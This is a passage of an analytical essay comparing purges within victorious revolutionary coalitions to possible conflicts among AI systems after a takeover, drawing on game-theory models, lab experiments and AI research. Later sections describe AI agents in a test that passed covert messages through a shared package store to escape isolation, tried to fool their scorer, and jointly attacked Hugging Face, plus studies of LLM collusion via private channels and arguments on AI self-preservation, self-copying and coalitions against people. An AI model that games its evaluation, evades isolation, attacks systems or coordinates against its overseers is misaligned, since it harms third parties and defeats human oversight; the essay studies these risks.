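In the example of the captured army, the faction that grew from 5 to 8 could give up its ability to remove its partners by itself if it disbanded enough troops to fall below 7. It would have to do this openly and in a way it could not quickly reverse. Disbanding troops would also leave it weaker if the old regime's supporters attacked, which is a good reason to refuse.

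A winner may also spare the losers because it could lose later. Egorov and Sonin describe a game in which two rivals fight repeatedly for power, and the winner of each round can kill the loser or let them live. Killing the loser makes the winner safe for a round. But a ruler who has killed a predecessor is dangerous to leave alive, so the next winner has more reason to kill that ruler. Rational players may end up always sparing the loser or always killing them. Mercy also depends on the winner thinking it might fall, which a faction that has just won and controls the police may find hard to imagine.

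### How well the models fit Russia and Iran

Acemoglu and colleagues' model fits the failed talks on an all-socialist government, because the Bolsheviks had less reason to share power once they were winning the fighting.

The other model adds a reason for the Left SRs to agree to the closing of the Constituent Assembly. In the table above, when α is 2, the middle faction gains slightly by helping the strongest remove the weakest. The SRs were weak in armed force, and removing them rid the Left SRs of a competitor for the peasants' support. The Left SRs were then the weaker of the two remaining factions, a position that is unsafe in both models.

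The end of that partnership fits the models less well. The stronger partner should attack first when α is above 1, but the Left SRs, the weaker partner, took up arms first. Players in these models care only about their share of the spoils, so the models cannot represent a quarrel over the peace with Germany. They also omit the Bolsheviks' need for a partner in the villages, which probably kept the alliance going longer than a comparison of armed strength would suggest.

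Another of Egorov and Sonin's examples may explain why the Bolsheviks resisted losing even some soviet elections. In it, a ruler would benefit from sharing some power but expects the new partner to use that share to take control. Suppose each period is worth 2 to the ruler if he rules alone, 3 if he shares power, and 1 if he has lost control. If the partner takes over after one period, the ruler gains from sharing only if he values the next period less than half as much as the present one. A more patient ruler refuses, even though both sides would prefer permanent sharing to his ruling alone. The weaker side cannot bind itself either, and the Left SRs could hardly have made a credible promise never to use a majority if they won one.

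In Iran, partners removed one another over four years. Acemoglu and colleagues expect a stable group to emerge in one step, because anyone who would be removed later would refuse to help with the first removal. An explanation based on a captured army fits Iran better, because the clergy's armed advantage grew after the victory. A partner could have joined when its position looked safe and been in danger two years later.

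In the newer model, partners also have a reason to stand by while the strongest faction removes their rivals. Suppose the strongest faction has grown to 8 while the others still have 4 and 3, with α at 2. If the strongest attacks the faction of 4, the faction of 3 has a 17 percent chance of final victory if it stands aside and 16 percent if it joins the victim. Standing aside raises the strongest faction's chance of taking everything from 57 to 70 percent. Either choice helps one rival to win, but each can be sensible for the weakest faction, and its own chances differ so little that an old grudge could decide which it makes.

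The Tudeh went further and supported the clergy against the MEK. In Polborn and Polborn's model, a third player never joins the stronger side in a fight that has already started, because it would risk losing that fight and, if its side won, would certainly face the strongest player next. The party might still fit the model if its support was mostly verbal, and so closer to standing aside. But its leaders expected socialism to gain ground after Khomeini, and relative strengths in the model are fixed. A party with that belief could help a dangerous ally now in the hope of being stronger when the alliance ended.

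The models are worst at explaining the fall of the Iranian liberals. Bazargan's government was among the first to fall, although his party had no militia. A calculation based on armed strength would give the party almost no share of power, and the clergy very little gain from removing it. But Khomeini's followers were fighting over what kind of state Iran would be, and an ally with no soldiers could still obstruct them by holding the prime minister's office.

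## Experiments on alliances that lose their common enemy

Formal models predict what factions would do if they cared only about the spoils and thought several moves ahead. Economists can test these predictions by paying volunteers to play a small game in which two allies beat an opponent and then settle who gets the prize. The experimenters assign the alliances and change one rule at a time, so they can separate causes that occur together in a revolution.

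### Former allies against strangers

In *Brothers in arms*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) had two allied players, A and B, compete against a lone opponent, C. All three choose how much to spend on the fight, and nobody gets that money back. The alliance's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so if A and B together spend 60 tokens and C spends 40, the alliance has a 60% chance of winning. If C wins, C keeps the whole prize. If the alliance wins, A and B divide the prize equally in one version of the game. In another version, they fight each other for the whole prize in a second contest under the same rules.

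With a prize of 450 tokens, players who care only about money would each spend 112.5 in the second contest. Together they would spend half the value of the prize, so beating C would be worth half as much to each as it would with an equal split. They should therefore spend a combined 18 tokens on the joint fight instead of 50.

Ke and colleagues found that expecting the second contest weakened the joint effort, and that former allies fought each other harder than strangers did. *Once the conflict is over* (2012), a summary from the economists' own research organisation, the Max Planck Society, adds that even allies who knew they would share the prize together spent only half as much as the lone player. Purely selfish players would spend in the same ratio, so by this measure the allies made no sacrifice for each other even before they won.

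An earlier version of the paper, *Brothers in Arms* (2010), came to different conclusions. Ke and colleagues had 240 students in Munich play 12 rounds, with partners drawn at random each time. Allies who were going to share the prize spent about a third of its value between them, slightly more than the lone player did. The prospect of a second contest did not significantly change allies' spending, although 48 percent of those who faced one admitted trying to spend less than their partner, compared with about a third of those who would share. Former allies also fought about as hard as strangers, spending 76 percent of the prize's value in the last six rounds, compared with 80 percent for strangers.

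The article and the draft probably use at least partly different data, since the allies spent as much as the lone player in one and half as much in the other. The findings changed between versions, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either comparison between former allies and strangers.

Neither version found that a shared victory makes people fight each other less. In the draft, 18 of 48 former allies said they had tried to keep spending low so that both players would do better, compared with 4 of 24 strangers, but this had no visible effect on average spending. In the early rounds, players spent more against a former ally who had spent heavily in the joint fight, apparently because they saw that ally as a dangerous rival. Similarly, Goldring and Matthews found that coup leaders purged officers who had helped lead the coup more often than they purged other officers.

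### When the winners can choose peace

In that game the rules decided whether A and B would fight. A follow-up, *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), let the winning allies decide. Each chose whether to split the prize or fight for it, and if only one of them wanted to fight, the fight went ahead nine times in ten. Each of the 282 students played one of four versions of the game for 24 rounds, with partners reshuffled between rounds.

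Former allies earned less on average by fighting than by splitting the prize. An equal split gave each ally 225 tokens, whereas those who fought spent an average of 165 tokens each, which left them with about 60. In one version, a random draw after the victory decided which ally would get 70 percent of the prize and which 30 percent. Even the smaller share, 135 tokens, was more than twice the average return from a fight.

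| Peaceful way to divide the prize | Alliances that beat the outsider | Winning allies who chose to fight | Winning alliances that fought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 48% | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| 70/30 split | 42% | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Equal split, after private statements of intent | 49% | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Equal split, after public statements of intent | 46% | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Players who cared only about money would never have fought. About three quarters of the winning alliances with an equal split shared the prize peacefully, even though either member could probably have forced a fight. The unequal split more than doubled the rate of fighting. Players offered 30 percent of the prize were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose a fight than players offered half, while those offered 70 percent were 11 points less likely.

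Ke and colleagues explain this with evolutionary models in which players try to do better than their rivals, even if they end up with less themselves. A player offered the smaller share may then prefer an expensive fight on equal terms. Resentment at an unfair offer would lead to the same behaviour. The experiment also can't show whether players reacted to an unfair share or to one smaller than their strength justified, because the two allies always had equal means in a fight and a 30 percent share was therefore both. A weak faction with a small share might be much less willing to fight for more.

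An ally who had spent 50 tokens more than the other against the outsider was roughly 5 percentage points more likely to choose a fight, perhaps because that player felt entitled to more of the prize. Allies who had contributed unequally also spent more on fighting each other. The Munich students could see exactly how much each ally had spent. Revolutionary partners rarely contribute equally and can argue for years about who did the most to win, so this kind of quarrel may be worse outside the laboratory.

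In two versions of the experiment, allies had to say before the joint fight whether they intended to share or fight each other afterward, though they could change their minds. When the statement was private, 81 percent said they would share, compared with 89 percent when their ally could see it. But the public statements did not reduce fighting. Among the winning allies who went back on a public statement, 69 percent had said they would share and then chose to fight.

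Players took threats more seriously than the fighting rates might suggest. Those whose ally had announced an intention to fight them spent about 31 tokens less on beating the outsider. Players who had privately said they would fight their ally spent about 40 tokens more on the joint fight than those who planned to share, so high spending was a poor sign that an ally would share. The players who planned to fight may simply have liked winning, or hoped to end up with the whole prize.

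The unequal version supports the published claim that expecting a fight weakens an alliance. Under an equal split, each ally spent an average of about 54 tokens on the joint fight. In the unequal version, each spent about 17 fewer, and the alliance won less often. The journal version of the study (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2015) reported the same main results.

The experiment also made sharing final, which revolutionary partners cannot do. Once both allies had chosen to share, the computer paid them, and neither could later take the rest. This removed much of the commitment problem. Most allies in the experiment stayed at peace, but real partners would probably do so less often.

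### Using a partner's contribution against it

Allies can also hold back because they fear arming a future enemy. *Partners or rivals?* (Chao, Ho and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Persia, which backed Sparta against Athens in the Peloponnesian War but was slow to send the money and ships it had promised. After winning, Sparta invaded Persia with a fleet that Persian aid had helped build.

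In the experiment, two alliances of two people compete. Each person invests between 0 and 20 units, and the alliance that invests more is more likely to win a prize of 2,000 points, which its members share. The winners then compete with each other for a prize of 18,000 points. In this second round, each can use some of what the other invested.

Under these rules, an extra unit costs 100 points. If everyone has invested equally so far, it raises the investor's expected winnings by about 2,500 points by making a joint victory more likely. But it also helps the partner in the second round. The expected loss from this is about 450 points if the partner can use 10 percent of the unit, and about 4,050 if the partner can use 90 percent. People who care only about points should therefore invest all 20 units in the first case and none in the second. Participants did invest significantly more when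 their partner could use little or none of their investment.

Chao and colleagues then let participants choose whether to use a little or a lot of their partner's investment. Some pairs could first agree to use only a little, though nothing enforced the agreement. The experimenters also varied whether people kept the same partner or got a new one each round.

Participants who could not talk almost always used as much as they could, even with the same partner every time. Those who could talk but kept changing partners rarely honoured their agreements. Only participants who could talk and kept the same partner often honoured their agreements, and they invested much more in the alliance. This may help explain why public statements failed in Munich, where Ke and colleagues kept reshuffling the partners.

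A revolution usually resembles the changing pairs more than the fixed ones. In the fixed pairs, the person who lost one round returned as an ally in the next and could stop cooperating, which a faction can't do once its leaders are in prison or dead. The Bolsheviks' situation in early 1918 was closer to a fixed pair because they still needed the Left SRs to carry out the land reform, and the alliance held for several months.

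Experiments that assign allies may also make alliances look worse than they are. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, found that players who chose to form an alliance were better at resisting the temptation to leave the spending to their partner. Players determined to spend more than average preferred to stand alone. When forced into an alliance, they spent even more while their partners spent less. Real factions choose their allies, though often from few options. Choosing one another may help them fight together, but it does not necessarily make them treat each other better after they win.

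### Alliances in Diplomacy and So Long Sucker

Alliances in some board games last longer than those in these experiments. In Diplomacy, players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private and reveal their moves at the same time, so anyone can promise one thing and do another.

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) examines games that people played online. In those games, a friendship that had lasted two seasons of play had a 35 percent chance of ending, and after ten or more seasons of mutual help, the chance of betrayal was 23 percent. Two players who had fought for two seasons had only a 7 percent chance of reconciling, which fell to 5 percent after more than ten seasons.

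The figures may show only that unreliable pairs break up early, not that working together makes people more loyal. They also don't separate betrayals that followed the defeat of a shared enemy from those that came while it was still strong. They are most useful here for showing that many alliances last a long time even in a game with many opportunities to cheat.

So Long Sucker is a harsher game. Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented it in 1950, according to *So Long Sucker* (2024), a mathematical analysis. Four players start with the same number of coloured chips, and the last player left wins. Players need help to survive, but only one can win, so even a faithful pair must eventually turn on each other. Having more chips doesn't reliably help, and a player can win without holding any.

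According to the same analysis, the inventors wanted the game to express Nash and Shubik's belief that people always act selfishly. Betrayal in So Long Sucker is poor evidence for that belief, because under the rules players cannot win without it.

The same problem affects software trained on the game. *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'* (2024) tested how well standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many moves and learns which ones lead to reward, could learn the rules and basic strategy. People usually pick these up within a few rounds. If such a program learns to betray its allies, it has learned that the game rewards betrayal. It has no prior commitments or wider aims that betrayal could put at risk.

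### Language models with a private channel

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a few agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would favour one another at the expense of the larger team they were supposed to help. The study concerns how a coalition forms inside a group. Its tasks had no common enemy or prize for victory, and the agents could not remove one another, so the results cannot show whether AI allies would purge one another.

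The researchers gave groups of agents jobs such as dividing up software tasks, scheduling meetings and moving patients between hospitals. The agents discussed the work and then each chose what to do. Normally they all used one public channel, but in the main test two of them also had a private one. The researchers calculated how much reward each agent had missed by not making its best available choice. The pair had an advantage if its members missed less, on average, than the other agents.

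Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models. The pair's advantage rose in 11 models when the researchers added the private channel without telling the pair to favour itself, and in 15 when they told the pair to maximise its combined reward.

The researchers call the first result "unprompted collusion", but the count alone is weak evidence for it. If the channel made no difference and each model's score was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of the 19 scores would rise about a third of the time. Fifteen or more, the count when models were told to collude, would rise about 1 percent of the time. The counts are therefore much stronger evidence that models will collude when told to than that they will do so on their own.

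The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to coordinate, and the researchers say they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. In one unprompted exchange, an agent told its partner which job it was taking and suggested they choose different ones, as a helpful colleague might.

The agents' messages were often a poor guide to their actions, and an observer who read only the messages would have missed some collusion and expected some that never happened. Another language model scored the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The score rose by a point or more in only 2 of the 19 models without instructions to collude, compared with 15 with them. Some agents also planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions.

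An agent's position mattered as well as its instructions. In the hospital task, one agent controlled supplies that the others needed. When the researchers told coalitions to pursue their own interests, those that included this agent usually succeeded, while coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer useful moves and often failed. Controlling supplies loosely resembles controlling armed force in a revolution, although a hospital department that loses out on supplies still takes part in the next decision.

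Partners came closest to a quarrel in a test of persuasion, where the researchers told colluding agents to influence the others by claiming authority or trading favours. This often helped, but in the worst case the reward that the colluders missed increased by a factor of 2.77. Both had gone for the task that suited them best and got in each other's way. They failed to divide the work even though they had the same instructions and a private channel, but there was no sign that either meant to harm the other.

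Most of the tests used teams built from a single model, which are closer to one faction than to a coalition. The tests also had only one round of decisions, so no agent could build a reputation or retaliate. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer systems have since surpassed, so the numbers may not hold for current models. A more capable model could be better at hiding collusion or better at following the team's goal.

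### What games can show about revolutions

Games differ in how strongly they encourage betrayal. So Long Sucker allows only one winner, while the follow-up by Ke and colleagues made peace more profitable than fighting. The fights in that follow-up are more informative because players chose to fight even though it earned them less. Even so, 24 percent is not a general human rate of betrayal, since one change to the sharing rule raised it to 54.5 percent and other changes could move it again.

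None of the contest experiments tests whether losing a common enemy causes allies to fight. In all of them, allies can turn on each other only after they win, so there are no cases with an undefeated enemy to compare with. The rules exclude betrayals like Chiang Kai-shek's attack on the Shanghai Communists, which came before the common enemy was defeated. The experiments instead test how winners react to an unfair division, a broken promise or the prospect of a second fight.

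The stakes were also very small. The prize in the follow-up was worth 10 euros a round, and participants earned 25 euros on average. A student who lost to a former ally was playing again a few minutes later, whereas members of real factions risk prison and death. People may also enjoy competing for a few euros but would not enjoy a civil war, so the experiments could overstate some reasons for fighting and leave out others.

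Language models learn from human writing, including stories about spies and traitors, so a model that betrays an ally in a game may be playing the part that the game suggests. A model might also behave well because it detects a test. Nakamura and colleagues tried to limit this by making their tasks resemble real work, but they did not measure whether the models detected that they were being tested.

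We can't yet say whether the human and AI results agree about betrayal, because the students in Munich were dividing a prize after a victory and the models were doing a shared job. The results do agree that stated intentions are an unreliable guide to action. Some of the students promised peace and then started a fight, while some of the models plotted together and then did little to carry out their plans.

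## Whether the causes of these purges would exist among AI systems

Several conditions contributed to these purges, including different goals, promises that nobody could enforce, unequal armed force, and fear of a coup or an invasion. Some of these would probably exist among AI systems too, but AI systems can also do things that no revolutionary party could, such as copy themselves.

Nearly all the evidence about AI systems is argument, though in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents together carried out a cyberattack that no person had asked for.

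### Whether AI systems would form a coalition at all

AI systems could purge their partners only if they had first formed a coalition, and some writers, including the economist Robin Hanson, doubt that they would ever unite against people. According to a critic in *Linkpost*, an online discussion of Hanson's essay *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), Hanson argued that people already live with the risk of coups by other people, and so need a special reason to worry about coups by AI systems.

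Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote in *Linkpost* that he expects AI systems to want different things from people, even if they also want different things from one another. The most obvious alliance would then be all the AI systems against all the people. He compared this to European colonisers, who took land from native peoples while fighting each other. People might instead join most of the AI systems against a single one, but he asked who would be "voted off the island next", since people would keep getting weaker relative to their allies.

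Hanson replied that he could believe AI systems would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against people. Kokotajlo had also mentioned how humans came to dominate horses. Hanson pointed out that horses are terrible at coordinating, and that they did not build humans or bring them into a horse society in which each human served a particular horse. AI systems, by contrast, start out serving particular people and companies.

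Kokotajlo answered that people would be as much worse at coordinating than AI systems as horses are than people. He imagined that Europeans in 1500 reach Atlantis, an island with the technology of ancient Greece. Its laws let the islanders use European tools but forbid them to understand how the tools work, so they hire more and more Europeans. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run the economy. Kokotajlo thinks the islanders should fear for their position long before then, even though the Europeans arrived as servants.

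The story is a good reply to the idea that servants stay obedient, but it assumes the Europeans act as one group. English and French settlers might have spent those three centuries fighting each other, with islanders on both sides.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that rival AI systems might still unite. He imagines a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but they meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe and understand each other better. Between two meetings with the tribe, they can discover its scheme, trade concessions and agree on a deal that leaves it out. Ruthenis expects AI systems to have the same advantage over people.

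A commenter on the essay objected that colonial powers cooperated very little and mostly raced to take land. Tribes did choose sides, and the commenter thought this helped some do much better than others. Both accounts fit parts of colonial history. Either way, the record is a bad sign for a victorious AI coalition, because the colonisers kept fighting each other over what they had taken.

Other writers do not expect an overthrow. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, thinks AI systems with unwanted goals will probably join society and campaign for legal rights, since no single one may ever be strong enough to seize power by surprise. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why a conflict would be between AI systems and people instead of between mixed groups of both. But he thinks that denying AI systems any rights would make a split between AI systems and people more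 likely, and he cites slave revolts in which the rebels killed free people indiscriminately. If these writers are right that AI systems need not unite against people, there may never be a winning AI coalition to break up, and the causes below matter only if one forms.

### Different goals and identical copies

AI systems from different developers could easily end up with different goals, even if the developers wanted the same thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that earned a reward for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the program ignored the coin and went to the end. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Two companies that train their systems on different data could produce different mistakes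 of this kind.

Copies of one system are less likely to be rivals. Bengio and colleagues think that several instances of the same superintelligent system, or a system and its improved versions, may naturally collude if they share goals. These systems would then count as one faction, so they would have no partners to purge.

Two copies can have identical code and still have conflicting goals. If each copy's goal is to keep itself running, they will compete for the last free computer, whereas two copies whose goal is to cure the same disease will not. Successive versions may also have conflicting goals. Bengio and colleagues warn that a self-preserving system might act urgently against people if it learned that a new version was about to replace it. Such a system would have little reason to treat the new version as an ally.

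Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems with different goals can also cooperate when each gains more by working together at people's expense. Human factions with deep disagreements have shared power too, as Mandela's ANC did with the National Party. Different goals are probably necessary for AI systems to purge their partners, at least in the broad sense that each wants the power for itself, but they would not make a purge certain.

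### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack arose from tests at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed it from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

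OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all used the same store of software packages, and some discovered they could leave messages in it by creating folders with long names. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board. Many looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer into passing them on impossible tasks.

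On 11 July about 700 of the agents were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. They acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the board's research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

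The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can act together on a large scale without permission. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Cotra wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." The incident also weakens a suggestion by a commenter on Ruthenis's essay that developers could prevent collusion by giving AI systems small, separate jobs with no memory of earlier ones. OpenAI also tried to separate its agents, though it let them run for days, and they found a way around the barrier.

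It is weaker evidence about coalitions. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so they were closer to one faction than to an alliance. Each agent had its own task to pass, which means that copies with separate aims were willing to help one another. However, a researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

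The incident shows nothing about how AI allies would divide power afterwards. Every agent could have benefited from a trick that fooled the scorer without leaving less for the others, whereas two rivals can't both use the same computer at full capacity. The agents had also won nothing worth sharing by early on 12 July, when many of their runs stopped at the same moment, apparently because something outside had shut them down. None of the investigation's seven questions was about how gains would be divided. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material and caught it making errors, so the size of the attack is more certain than the motives of individual agents.

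### Promises between AI systems

AI systems that had overthrown human control would have no court or police force above them. They would therefore face the same commitment problem unless they could bind themselves in some other way. Ruthenis thinks they could, partly because of how they would reason.

For a given situation and set of goals, some decisions are better than others. Ruthenis concludes from this that AI systems will reason more alike as they get better at reasoning, until each can predict the others by examining its own thinking. A system that considered betraying its allies would realise that they were considering the same thing, and that everyone would lose if they all did it. If it decided to cooperate, it could expect them to cooperate too.

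This works best between systems in the same position. Suppose two systems each choose to keep a bargain or attack. Each gets 3 if both keep it and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the two are certain to choose alike, the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each, so both should keep the bargain.

After a takeover, however, one system might hold most of the computing power and be able to win no matter what its partner does. The two would then face different choices. The stronger system could predict that its partner would attack if their positions were reversed, but that would give it little reason to spare its partner. Ruthenis's argument might still hold if the systems chose a policy before they knew which would win, as people buy insurance before they know who will fall ill. But the winner would have to keep to that policy after learning that it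 had won.

In his other main argument, Ruthenis assumes that superintelligent systems could work out how to state their own values exactly and inspect another agent's code to check whether it had them. They could then build a single successor to pursue a weighted mix of their goals and give it all their resources, which would leave no partner with the means to purge another.

The systems would have to write their successor's goals carefully. Suppose the successor gives system A's goals a weight of 0.6 and system B's a weight of 0.4. A and B want to use 100 units of computing power for different things, and each values every unit equally. A successor that maximised the weighted sum would use all 100 units for A's purpose, which scores 60, while a 60–40 split scores only 52. B would have agreed to a design that gave it nothing. To prevent this, the builders could write a fixed division into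 the successor's goals, or make each extra unit worth less than the one before. For example, if the successor maximises the weighted sum of the logarithms of the two amounts, its best choice is 60 units for A and 40 for B.

The timing is a more serious problem. Ruthenis accepts that AI systems could not build the successor while people were still around. They would have to overthrow people first, relying on a promise to build it later, and the strongest system could break that promise in the meantime.

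He also concedes that, if the argument from similar reasoning fails, each builder could try to sabotage the successor so that it favoured that builder's own values. He replies that people sometimes manage such joint projects, including international treaties, and that superintelligent systems would surely do at least as well. Cryptography might also let them approve the successor only if it had the agreed values.

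Assadi is more doubtful about code inspection. Modern AI systems are neural networks, which he describes as opaque even to themselves and more like brains than like formally verifiable software. Partners could show one another their weights, the numbers that make up a network, but he thinks this would remove only some of the obstacles to trust. He also considers "treaty bots", AI systems that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. One party could build in a back door, and a less sophisticated partner might be unable to inspect the bot properly.

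Assadi's description fits current systems better, while Ruthenis is writing about systems that can already read one another's goals. The order in which AI systems gain abilities therefore matters a great deal, because a coalition that could take over before its members could verify one another's goals would face much the same commitment problem as a human one. Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility that superintelligent systems might cooperate more easily than people, helped by fast communication, better tools for understanding networks or better decision theory.

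The agents in the OpenAI tests used simpler methods. They posted HOLD messages to ask others to leave something alone, and some announced risky steps in advance so that others could veto them, though one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. After another agent accidentally impersonated a peer, several began to sign their messages cryptographically, which can show which agent made a promise but not whether that agent will keep it. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 19 agents that posted keys and 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July.

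Some agents kept promises even when doing so could harm their own tasks. One agent had agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its task. It tried to put the experiment off for two hours, but seems to have gone ahead after another agent urged it to honour its commitment. A different agent first suggested setting "trip-wires" that would report on the scorer after an agent submitted its work. Other agents tried this at some risk to themselves, but the agent that suggested it deleted its own trip-wire minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high for the information it might gain.

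### Captured computing power and faster self-improvement

In the formal models, a safe coalition can become unsafe when one faction captures an army. Capturing computing power might have the same effect among AI systems. Bengio and colleagues note that a system can run as many copies of itself as its computing resources allow, so one that seized a partner's data centres could run more copies and would leave its partner able to run fewer. Captured computers might also be easier to use than a captured army. Soldiers can desert or refuse orders, as the Petrograd garrison did in February 1917, but a computer will run whatever its new owner installs, if the owner can get past its security.

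The comparison has limits. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which a partner might control. An AI system that owned the chips might need one that ran the power stations, much as the Bolsheviks needed the Left SRs in the villages. A system with copies on many networks would also be harder to disarm than a militia in one city.

The balance could shift without any seizure if one system improved itself faster than its partners. Bengio and colleagues argue that peace is stable when each side knows the other can destroy it, but not when one side finds a way to destroy the other with high certainty. They are mainly concerned with conflict between people and AI systems, but the same danger would exist between two AI systems.

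How quickly a small lead could become decisive depends partly on the returns to research. Assadi discusses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. If AI systems do the research on a fixed supply of chips, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

The value of r also determines whether a lead grows. Suppose two systems have equal computing power, share no discoveries, and do research at a speed proportional to their efficiency. One of them has done 10 percent more research. If r is 2, by the time the trailing system has multiplied its research by five, the leader will have done 83 percent more research. If r is 0.5, its lead will have shrunk to about 4 percent.

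Assadi thinks there is perhaps an even chance that r has been above 1 in recent AI research, though he calls the estimates extremely noisy. Recent progress also relied on more chips and more data. In a rapid burst of self-improvement, the number of chips would be fixed and the systems would have to generate all their own data, so he puts the chance of an explosion driven by software alone at 5 to 10 percent. These figures are one writer's judgement from around the start of 2026. A coalition could also become unbalanced much more slowly, as in Iran, where the clergy took about two years to build up their Guards.

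Software can also be easier to copy than an army. If the trailing system could steal or rediscover the leader's improvements, the two systems might stay roughly equal in power. The calculation above leaves out this possibility, which could matter as much as r.

The OpenAI agents also had unequal resources, because each run had a limited budget. The agent that coordinated much of the early work had a large budget. It assigned other agents to find peers with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments that could end their runs. But it had gained its position partly because the agent that started the board gave it a file of notes and unfinished projects. The newcomer was given the file because it had the same task and more budget to continue the research. Leaders of human factions rarely hand over so willingly, though these two agents had the same goal.

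### Partners who help to remove one another

In Iran, the clergy's partners helped to remove one another until few were left. AI systems might be more careful. Assadi argues that AI systems with property of their own would hesitate to seize people's property, because each would wonder whether it was next. He gives the example of Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could change the law to take it, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse.

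The same reasoning could protect the weaker members of an AI coalition, but it would be unreliable there. The members would already have taken control from people by force, so each would have seen the others seize what they wanted from a weaker party. They might respond by defending whichever member was attacked first, or by attacking before they were attacked themselves.

Assadi himself describes situations in which this restraint would fail. A single system might be strong enough not to need anyone else, or AI systems might settle on a rule that protected only AI systems, or only those unusually good at coordinating. A rule that protected every AI system could keep the coalition together because every member would benefit, but one that favoured the best coordinators could leave out an older or slower partner.

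Ruthenis's argument about communication supports the same conclusion. If two powers can agree terms against a tribe because they talk to each other more often, two fast AI systems could agree terms against a slow one after the victory. The two fast systems would still face a commitment problem, which in the formal models can stop them from attacking.

### War, fear and death

War made purges harsher in Russia and Iran, although the first removals came before the main fighting. An AI coalition that had taken control from people everywhere would have no foreign government to fight, but it could still face people trying to regain power, AI systems loyal to them, or new systems trained in secret. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that rogue superintelligent systems could coexist with human-controlled ones. Partners in the coalition might then suspect one another of making deals with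 the human side, much as Khomeini's followers suspected the liberals of plotting with Washington. A quick and complete takeover would give them much less reason for such suspicion.

It would also leave the coalition without a common enemy. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay compares misaligned AI systems to Germany and Japan in the Second World War, a coalition of necessity whose members would almost certainly have come into conflict if they had won. Nobody can check that prediction. The commenter also mentions the conflict between the Western allies and the Soviet Union after 1945, which did happen but never became a direct war.

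Human leaders may also purge their partners because they expect to be killed if they lose. An AI system may likewise try to preserve itself, even if it doesn't fear death as people do. Bengio and colleagues argue that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal. For example, a system whose goal is to build telescopes can't build them if someone deletes it.

However, a system that cares only about its goal could accept the deletion of one of its copies if others carried on the work. It could still fight hard to stop a partner from deleting every copy, since that would be a complete defeat.

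The OpenAI agents sometimes gave up their own runs for the group. In one experiment, an agent tried to bring down its own target program to see whether a modified version would replace it. Another agent had told it to proceed if it accepted "permadeath". An agent with a very large remaining budget was reluctant to end its run, but then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

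These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Many of the agents had little budget left or believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing, and most of the agents they helped were copies of the same model. Their behaviour fits the idea that an AI system may be willing to sacrifice one instance for its own side, but it is little evidence of whether the whole side would give way to a rival.

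Merging could remove much of the fear, because each partner's goals would survive in the successor. Storage could also reduce it. A partner that expected to have its files kept if it lost, and to be restarted later, would have less reason to strike first out of fear, though it would also risk less by attacking.

An AI system's ability to copy itself could make a purge harder to finish. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system with hacking skills could spread copies of itself across the internet, so that people would struggle to turn it off. Another AI system might have the same difficulty. If it could never be sure it had found every copy of its rival, it might decide that a settlement would take less effort than a purge, or it might keep searching for hidden copies long after winning.

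### How well each cause carries over

The last column rates how likely each cause would be to exist among AI systems that had taken over together. The ratings are judgements based on the arguments above and are not probabilities of a purge.

| Cause | Support in the human cases | AI counterpart | Confidence that it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different goals | Mixed; some factions shared power despite deep disagreements | Systems from different developers, or copies that each want to preserve themselves | Moderate for different developers; low for copies with a shared goal |
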